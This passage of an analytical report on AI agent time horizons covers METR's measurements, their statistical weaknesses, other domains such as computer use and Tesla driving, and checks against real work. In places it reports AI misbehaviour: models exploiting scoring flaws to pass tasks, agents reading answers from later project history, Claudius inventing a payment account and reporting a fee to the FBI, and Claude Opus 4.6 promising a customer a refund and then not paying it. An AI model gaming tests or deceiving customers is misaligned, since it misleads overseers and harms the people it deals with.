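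Even the enlarged task set was soon too easy. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had forecast slower progress that January, reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra noted that the set contained only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

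The interval widens because a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the horizon. Suppose tests show only that a model succeeds on between 45% and 65% of 16-hour tasks. If its success curve has the same slope as GPT-5's, its horizon could be from 12 to 34 hours. To narrow that range, METR would need tasks hard enough that the model usually fails them.

A shortage of hard tasks also makes the results sensitive to how METR analyzes them. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) concludes that reasonable analysis choices mostly give results within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted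 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added open-ended tasks requiring judgment, on which models did worse than people, and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

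A week is a rough figure, and precise ones will take many hours of skilled work. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task, which would take 160 hours for a 40-hour task. At that rate, the entire human effort behind the original paper would have covered only about 16 such tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR already relied more on estimates for the longest tasks than for the shorter ones.

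### What the number doesn't mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are a person's working time, though people often take them to mean how long an agent can work before it fails. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, but an agent could also run for a day on a task that takes a person 20 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects this misreading and several others.

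The person in the comparison is also new to the project. METR gives its contractors the same instructions as the agents and no other background, so a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. When Kwa and colleagues tried agents on problems from METR's own codebase, the agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent can replace a day of an experienced employee's work, even in software.

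An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Retrying therefore helps only with the mixed third. If each attempt at those tasks is a coin toss, three attempts raise the overall success rate from 50% to about 62%, compared with 87.5% if every task were a coin toss. A user who knew which tasks were in the first third could delegate them with much more confidence than the average success rate would justify, but the horizon alone isn't enough to identify them.

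METR wants each long task to be a connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. It counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could divide them up.

Cotra argues that this definition becomes harder to apply as tasks get longer. One person has to hold a whole debugging problem in mind, but teams normally divide a month-long software project into parts. If such projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some planning and others carrying out the parts. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring long projects by the calendar time a large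 team would need, which would better reflect how much of the work people have to do in sequence.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from its human time and from which models solved it, and they allowed the increase in difficulty per doubling to vary to fit the data.

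The average difficulty of tasks for AI rose fairly steadily with human completion time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The bend also improves predictions on tasks left out of the fitting. Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, fitted their two models to four, and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. Both statistical models predicted more accurately than the standard curve on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, around the time of GPT-4. Some of the revised horizons for those AI models fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

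The order claim therefore holds across METR's full set of tasks, but human time barely ranks the tasks in this range. This may be partly because of how METR assembled the set. Kwa and colleagues saw success drop sharply between the single-step tasks of under a minute, which they wrote specially, and the longer tasks, which came from other collections.

The finding matters less for the newest models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes. All the curves Nguyen and Fithian tried gave nearly the same results for the strongest models. They also calculated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential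 trend, but they warn that the relationship could bend again for tasks longer than the 30 hours covered.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues more broadly that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so questions about whether progress is accelerating may have no good answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats each doubling of task length as an equal gain in intelligence. A narrower forecast, such as when agents will finish week-long software tasks, can avoid the problem because it uses the dates on which agents reached shorter lengths, whether or not the steps between those lengths were equal.

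### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid measured time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on November 29, is a reanalysis that carries this uncertainty through to the results.

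The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Their intervals were 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time is more robust because it depends on the ratios between models' horizons. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the ratios stay the same. Kwa and colleagues similarly trusted the slope of the trend more than any single point, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

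METR's human completion times could be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long as a guide to expert work, because its contractors lacked background knowledge. But the times also exclude failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original paper succeeded. The people who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The two corrections don't simply cancel out, because the first concerns a worker who knows the project and the second concerns a typical newcomer.

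An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be checked with the public data. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, recent models' horizons would be too low, and the true trend would be faster than the published one.

A similar error may have affected a check in the original paper. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated human times. Models' horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, roughly half the 143 days found on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. The SWE-bench time estimates assumed an engineer who already knew the code, and they were especially low for the easiest problems. That would make weak models' horizons too short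 and exaggerate later growth.

Models can also distort the scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to pass without doing the task. METR therefore searches for such runs, automatically and by hand, and rescores them.

### Messier tasks

The largest remaining doubt is how closely METR's tasks resemble ordinary software work. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for messiness and found that each additional messy feature was linked to a success rate about 8 points lower, which gives some idea of how much the difference matters. On GPT-5's curve, a drop of that size, from 50% to 42%, corresponds to a task about one and a half times as long. The comparison is rough because the 8-point estimate came from earlier models and the features aren't equally important.

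Agents struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given. Newer models repeated failed actions less often but gave up too early more often. In the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read, o1 gave up too early in 16 of 32 and GPT-4 in 8 of 31. Some of that change may be because o1 failed on harder tasks, since it solved many of the tasks that GPT-4 failed.

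Agents have improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, which supports the timing claim because a constant handicap only delays progress. Suppose agents' horizon on some messier software work is a tenth as long as on METR's tasks, and both grow at the same rate. The horizon on the messier work is then 3.3 doublings behind, or about two years at the original pace and one year at the current one.

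But the evidence for a constant handicap is limited. Even METR's messier tasks were fairly tidy, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program scores it. If developers improve their models mainly by training on checkable tasks, the handicap on other work could grow.

### How well the trend predicted later horizons

We can do a simple test of the timing claim using the months since o3's release. In April 2025, o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra was available 17 months later.

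| Forecast from April 2025 | Horizon in September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Doubling every 207 days, the trend since 2019 | About 10 hours |
| Doubling every 143 days, the trend among 2024 models | About 23 hours |
| METR's later result for GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

Both forecasts were too low. The long-run trend was off by a factor of four, or two doublings, so it would have placed a 40-hour horizon more than a year too late. The recent trend was off by less than a factor of two, well within the measurement uncertainty. The task set also changed between the two dates, so part of the difference may not reflect progress.

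These forecasts were still good compared with those of the driverless car industry, and they erred in the opposite direction. Someone who looked at METR's chart in early 2025 would have been right to expect agents to move from tasks of an hour or two to tasks of at least a full working day within a year and a half. For software tasks that a program can score, progress on shorter tasks has been useful for predicting when models would be able to finish longer ones.

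Kwa and colleagues also forecast when models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, though they said 2027 or even late 2026 was possible if the faster trend continued. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in spring 2027. At the original pace, they would get there in late 2027, still more than a year before the central estimate.

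The assumed pace of growth matters more for longer forecasts, and past horizons can't show which pace is right. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR had found that an exponential fit the data through March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date), but that comparison couldn't show whether the exponential growth rate would later change, as it apparently did.

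A forecaster therefore has to consider what caused the speed-up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizable share of computing budgets. November's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet. From 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would grow to about 400 hours in a year at that pace, or to about 130 hours at the original pace.

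## The same measure applied to computer use, driving and video

METR's original time horizons come from software and research tasks, but forecasters often apply the trend to AI work in general. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tested whether the trend holds more broadly by estimating horizons for nine existing benchmarks and for Tesla's driver-assistance software. METR ran almost no new experiments and mostly inferred the horizons from scores that other people had published.

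### From a published score to a horizon

Some benchmarks have published results for each task, or separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. METR fitted its usual logistic curve to those results to estimate both the horizon and how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Other benchmarks have only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both. For these, METR assumed that success falls at the average rate found on its own tasks, where each doubling of length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, and then found the horizon that would produce the published score.

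The assumption matters most when a score is far from 50%. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person 10 minutes and a model completes 20% of them, odds of 1 to 4. The model's horizon is about 2 minutes if each doubling of task length divides the odds by 1.8, but 24 seconds if each doubling divides them by 1.35. METR tested the shortcut on its own software tasks, where it had the full results. The estimates were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two.

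The human times are rough too. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop computer tasks. METR used the length of recorded demonstrations as the human time, then increased it to allow for the 28% of tasks that human testers failed. For contest mathematics, METR's Thomas Kwa drew on his experience of taking one exam and timed himself on 28 problems for a different problem set.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in early to mid 2025 | Doubling time |
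| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | Measured by time between failures | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

Software was therefore not an outlier among intellectual tasks. The computer-use agents were much weaker, and METR suggested that poor tools might be part of the reason. The OSWorld paper had found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled. But agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot, so inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation.

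### Why video has no horizon

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. On Video-MME, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although no video in the test is longer than an hour.

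METR considered the possibility that long videos just contain more irrelevant footage. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of the video a viewer needs to see to answer each question. Accuracy fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the uncertainty interval included zero.

The most likely explanation is that questions about long videos don't take many more steps to answer than questions about short ones. A person can also skip through an hour of footage in a few minutes, so video length isn't a good estimate of human working time. METR left out benchmarks where, for most models, doubling the task length divided the odds of success by less than 1.28.

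Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of real freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs. Before estimating a horizon for a new kind of work, a forecaster therefore has to check that human time predicts failure there.

### How long a lagging domain takes to catch up

Suppose two domains have the same doubling time, *D*, and the leader's horizon is *G* times as long as the laggard's. The laggard has to double log₂(*G*) times to reach the level where the leader is now, so

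lag = *D* × log₂(*G*)

A 40-fold gap is about 5.3 doublings, and a 100-fold gap is about 6.6. With a doubling time of 4 months, the lags are about 21 and 27 months. METR likewise described computer use as about two years behind.

The lag estimate is only as reliable as the doubling time. With METR's range of 2 to 6 months, the lag for a fortyfold gap is 11 to 32 months. After that time, the lagging domain has reached only the level where the leading domain started. If both domains keep doubling every 4 months, the leading domain will still be 40 times ahead two years later. To close the gap in 21 months, the lagging domain would have to double every 2 months while the leading domain continued to double every 4.

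The formula fails when the lagging domain improves more slowly. A thousandfold gain, such as from one minute to about 17 hours, takes ten doublings. That is about 3 years at 3.6 months per doubling, the recent pace for software, but about 17 years at 20 months per doubling, the pace METR estimated for Tesla. In a single year, a domain that doubles every 4 months improves eightfold and one that doubles every 20 months improves by half, so the gap between them grows more than fivefold.

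### Computer use since 2025

When OSWorld appeared in April 2024, the best agent completed 12% of its tasks and human testers completed 72%, according to systems-analysis.ru. The later scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results.

| Date | System | OSWorld score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | Best agent at launch | 12% |
| July 2025 | Agent S2.5, using o3 | 56% |
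| December 2025 | Agent S3, choosing among ten attempts | 72.6% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed's agent | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 on its own | 86% |

Part of the rise comes from changes to the test. Epoch AI found that a July 2025 update altered most of the tasks' instructions and that OSWorld's maintainers had since changed another 10%. Fixing broken tasks raises scores even if agents haven't improved. About 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and an agent can do much of the work in another 30% with scripts, so agents also score higher when they get better at programming. When Epoch AI reviewed the test, about a tenth of the tasks had serious errors, which would leave little room for scores above 90%.

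OSWorld also became too easy to measure a horizon. Its median task takes a person about two minutes, and a score of 86% on two-minute tasks is weak evidence of how an agent would do on 30-minute ones. In June 2026, the same research group released *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, 48 times the original's. In one task, an agent files an expense claim by reading a policy, matching receipts to bank charges and finding an employee's details in an old report. A new email arrives halfway through and changes what the agent should do.

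Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks on the old test and 20.6% on the new one. If every task took the median time for its test, a logistic curve through those two scores would cross 50% at a task length of about 17 minutes. If 100 minutes was a typical horizon for the leading domains in March 2025, METR's results imply a computer-use horizon of about 1 to 2.5 minutes at that time. Doubling every 4 months for 15 months would have raised it to between 13 and 34 minutes, a range that includes the estimate for Opus 4.8.

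The official leaderboard for the new test had added no results since June 25 when Yutori checked it in September, so newer results mostly come from the companies themselves. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) tracks these later scores. Steel.dev notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks, but that both the tasks and the grading were modified. Assuming the same slope as for Opus 4.8, this score implies a horizon of about an hour, slightly above the 23 to 57 minutes the formula gives for September 2026.

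Computer use has therefore nearly reached the level software had in early 2025, about as quickly as the formula implied. METR's software result for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, so computer use still trails software by a factor of around 40.

Most headlines about this test report the partial score, which is much higher than the share of tasks completed. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and the partial score is the average share of them that an agent passes. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score. Simular's agent had almost the same partial score, 73.0%, but completed only 28.25% of the tasks. An expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong account code earns most of the points, but somebody still has to find and fix the mistake.

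The 17-minute estimate also fits poorly with results on shorter tasks. A model with that horizon should complete about 40% of 30-minute tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which aren't far behind Opus 4.8, completed only 20% to 24% of the new test's tasks shorter than 45 minutes. The old test's tasks were simpler as well as shorter, so a curve through both tests probably overestimates what agents could do on short, realistic tasks.

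The time the new tasks take people still partly predicts how hard they are for agents. Agents did badly on 76% of the tasks that take people more than two hours and on 44% of those that take less than half an hour. But only 11% of the short tasks were easy for agents. One difficulty was a moving pop-up window, which a person closes without thinking. An agent decides where to click from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that software horizons "transfer only partially" to general computer use.

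The reasons agents fail have also changed. They now mostly click and type accurately, but they lose track of instructions, miss messages that arrive during the task, and submit work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and fixing their own mistakes. Better clicking may explain much of the improvement since 2024, and these other problems may not be solved as quickly.

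### Driving as time between failures

Driving has no fixed set of tasks to pass or fail, so METR counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. A disengagement is when the driver takes over from the software. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is ln(2), or about 0.69, times the average time between them.

METR converted miles into minutes by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's software was averaging 40 miles of city driving between critical disengagements, up from 21. Forty miles at 30 mph takes 80 minutes, which gives a horizon of about 55 minutes.

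The driving horizon is a failure rate expressed in different units. A long drive is closer to a thousand separate math problems than to a week of debugging, because driving doesn't require much memory of the previous hour. So the driving horizon is useful for tracking Tesla's progress, but it isn't really comparable with a software horizon of the same length.

METR's figures come from the FSD Community Tracker, a website that collects reports from volunteer owners (FSD is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for the software). When Tesla claimed a threefold improvement in one release, Electrek pointed out that the company had never published official figures for miles between interventions. On the tracker, a disengagement is critical if the driver took over for safety, such as to avoid an accident or stop the car running a red light. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane is non-critical.

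Owners decide when to switch the software on, and they may avoid roads where they expect it to fail. They also differ in how soon they get nervous and take over. The mix of roads matters too, because more city driving can make the same software look worse. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight to deal with this, but it's still a problem for anyone using Tesla's fleet totals. Motorhead (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the city share of those miles rose from 36% to 42% in about a year.

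Tesla's own evidence doesn't settle the matter. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard for European regulators, reports much lower collision rates with the software than without it. But Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for traffic, weather or time of day, all of which may affect when people use the software. The comparisons also measure the driver and the software together.

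METR was more concerned that Tesla probably wasn't the best company to measure. Waymo seemed far ahead but didn't publish the data METR needed. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes one company's product, and the best driving systems may have improved faster.

### Tesla's software since 2025

*The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, published in June 2026, reanalyzed the volunteers' data. The table uses each major version's release with the most data, and a combined figure for version 14.

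| Version | Miles between critical disengagements |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 128 |
| 11 | 208 |
| 12 | 209 |
| 13 | 395 |
| 14, all releases to June 2026 | About 1,950 |

The distance tripled between versions 10 and 13, then rose fivefold with version 14. The analysis estimates a doubling time of 0.97 years, much shorter than METR's 20 months. But it gives each data point half the weight of the next newer one, and the two newest are both from version 14, so that version gets about three quarters of the weight. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that progress has sped up, but not that the distance will keep doubling every year.

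Small samples have already misled people about this software. The first release of version 14 appeared to go 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, but that figure fell sharply as more owners received the software. Most of the drop was a statistical artifact, because the high figure came from a few drivers who had reported hardly any failures. With only four failures on record, the estimated distance is uncertain by about 50% either way. As the software improves, more miles are needed to measure how often it fails, just as METR needs harder and harder tasks to measure the best models.

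At METR's assumed speeds, 1,950 miles is about 50 hours of driving, which gives a horizon of roughly 35 hours, close to GPT-6 Astra's horizon for software. But a car with that horizon isn't ready to drive without supervision, because someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would have to prevent a dangerous error about every eight weeks.

The analysis takes as its target the level at which, by its account, Waymo removed its safety drivers, about 30,000 city miles between disengagements, or 48,000 miles of mixed driving. That is about 25 times version 14's distance, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, Tesla's software gets there around 2031. At METR's pace it would take until early 2034. (Tesla has put driverless taxis on the road without waiting for this threshold, though only in a few cities.)

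Tesla began releasing version 15 on November 21, 2026, and said it had cut critical interventions by a factor of 25. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla didn't say what it was comparing with. If the baseline was the tracker's 1,950 miles between critical interventions, the claim would imply about 49,000 miles. Faisal (2026) cites a similar outside estimate of 50,000 in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*. If these figures are right, one release made the improvement that the June analysis expected to take until 2031.

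The baseline matters a lot, though. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* reports that Tesla said in August its software drove more than 25,000 miles between interventions. A 25-fold improvement on that would be 625,000 miles. Even at the lower figure of about 50,000 miles per critical disengagement, volunteers would have to drive about half a million miles with version 15 to record ten, so an independent check will take a while. Until then, the best public evidence is that Tesla's software has improved faster than METR's trend implied but much more slowly than software agents have.

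### Which kinds of work get a benchmark

These domains are not a random sample of work. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Researchers may also prefer to write tests for abilities they expect to improve soon, because a benchmark is of little use if every model scores zero on it for years. Both selection effects would make AI progress look faster than it is across work as a whole.

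The construction of *OSWorld 2.0* shows how this happens even when researchers try hard to be realistic. Companies rarely share complete workflows, which often contain private data. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to do in large numbers. About 90% of the final tasks came from a small team that learned the software from tutorials, manuals and practice. The team removed any task that stayed ambiguous after revision, which is sensible for scoring, but ambiguity is part of what makes office work difficult.

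Selection can also lower scores. Researchers wrote the second OSWorld after agents had nearly mastered the first, and they deliberately included difficulties that earlier tests lacked. This is partly why its first scores were low, as they were on ARC-AGI. This kind of selection affects the level of a horizon more than its growth, so doubling times are safer to compare across domains than starting scores.

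Driving was the only domain in METR's comparison with data from ordinary use, and it was the slowest to improve. One case can't show that real use generally lags behind benchmarks, especially a case that involves a physical machine and a single company. But METR had hardly any other domains to check this against. Few of its domains had short horizons, and METR notes that its benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

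These missing domains matter most for forecasting when AI can do whole jobs. If nine tenths of a job depends on skills that double every 4 months and the rest on a skill that doubles every 20 months, an agent may soon do most of the work, but when it can do the job alone depends almost entirely on the slower skill.

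## From passing a test to doing usable work

Apart from the driving records, the comparisons so far have been between tests. Checking the readiness claim requires comparing a test with the job it stands for. This takes a lot of work because someone who knows the job has to inspect what the agent produced. Researchers have done it for software fixes, a small shop, office work at a research organisation, and the design of AI tests.

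### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the best-known coding benchmark, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An agent gets the code as it was before somebody fixed the problem and writes its own change. A program then runs tests that came with the original fix. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the shared code, are harder to satisfy than the tests because they will have to read and repair that code for years.

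METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared passing tests with producing usable work on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, using an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For one randomly chosen attempt per task, METR staff judged whether the project could merge the change (add it to the shared code) without substantial extra work. They looked for missing or incorrect functions, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting violations and other bad code.

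The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 18 changes was ready to merge. Many were fixable. METR estimated that code that passed the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would spend on the whole task. The sample was small, though. If 15% of the agent's changes were good enough to merge, a sample of 18 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written everything they read.

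METR (2026) dealt with several of these weaknesses in a larger study. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models that were released between June 2024 and September 2025. The changes covered 95 problems, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted, without knowing which changes came from people and which from AI.

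Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR treats the rejections as noise in the maintainers' decisions, so it divides every model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, scores 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than on the tests.

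| Reason for rejection | What the maintainer found |
| --- | --- |
| Code quality | The code is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions |
| Breaks other code | The change damages something elsewhere in the project |
| Core functionality | The change doesn't solve the reported problem, or has bugs |
| Other | The maintainer recorded no specific reason |

Some of these reasons matter more than others. A badly organized but correct change takes up maintainers' time later, while a change that breaks other code harms users as soon as the project releases it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't work properly. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the main improvement was that changes that would have failed the tests now passed, and their only problem was poorly written code. Claude Sonnet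 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

The most important limit is that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't satisfy maintainers, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the quality problems. The study therefore measures what an agent delivers without help, which is what the readiness claim is about. The tasks were also small. The average human fix changed about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. The newest model tested is now more than a year old.

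Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can fail a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had failed a valid solution.

Benchmark scores can overstate or understate what agents can do. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the step-by-step records of agents' work as well as their scores. Some agents had found the answer in the project's later history, which inflated their scores. But on τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service job, errors and ambiguities in the tasks made the scores understate by nearly half how often the best agents could succeed five times out of five.

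The same records contained failures that a pass rate can't distinguish. An agent that makes a typing error and an agent that deletes a branch of a project's code both score zero. In customer service, some agents charged or refunded customers more than twice the right amount. A benchmark can therefore underrate an agent's ability while not revealing the mistakes that would make a company unwilling to use it.

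### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, published Vending-Bench in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. A formula determines how much customers buy, based on things like price, weather and the day of the week. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

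Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while a person finished with $844 in a single run of the simulation. But the model's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, and even good models sometimes broke down completely. In one run, Claude wrongly believed that an order had arrived, failed to find the goods, decided to close the business, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

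The following month, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work. In about a month, the shop's net worth fell from around $1,000 to less than $800.

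Much of the loss came from ordinary bad business decisions:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- It bought metal cubes as a novelty after a customer asked for one, then sold them for less than they cost.
- It gave employees a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were employees. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts and was offering them again within days.
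- For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.

It also had a breakdown like those in the simulation. At the end of March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next day it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

Vending-Bench therefore predicted the breakdowns but not the discounts. It simulated customers with a formula, while Anthropic's staff could ask for discounts and complain about fairness, and some enjoyed seeing what they could get. In environment-ladder terms, the real shop added people who react to the agent, and this alone was enough to turn a profitable business into a losing one.

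Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. It had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, opened shops in New York and London, and added better tools, including customer records and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thought procedures helped most, especially requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

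A second AI agent, added as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Staff could still lead the agents into mistakes. Claudius was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which has been illegal in the United States since 1958, and it offered a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The Wall Street Journal put a similar machine in its newsroom, where reporters persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

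| Setting | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vending-Bench, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $500 grew to $2,218 on average |
| Anthropic's shop, spring 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About $1,000 shrank to less than $800 |
| Vending-Bench 2, November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $500 grew to about $3,800 on average |
| Anthropic's shops, later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Few weeks with a loss |
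| The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, late 2025 | Claude | A loss of more than $1,000 |

The amounts aren't directly comparable, because the businesses started with different sums and ran for different lengths of time. The trend is more informative, since newer models earned more in the simulation and the real shops also improved. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together, so nobody knows how much the model contributed. The newsroom result also shows how strongly the outcome depends on the customers, because its machine lost money during months when Anthropic's shops were mostly profitable.

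Andon Labs made the second version of its simulation more realistic by adding dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000, partly by promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay it. A real shop that did this would soon face legal trouble or lose its customers, so beyond a certain point a higher simulated profit can be evidence against readiness.

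### Office work at Epoch AI

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short, though they were the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

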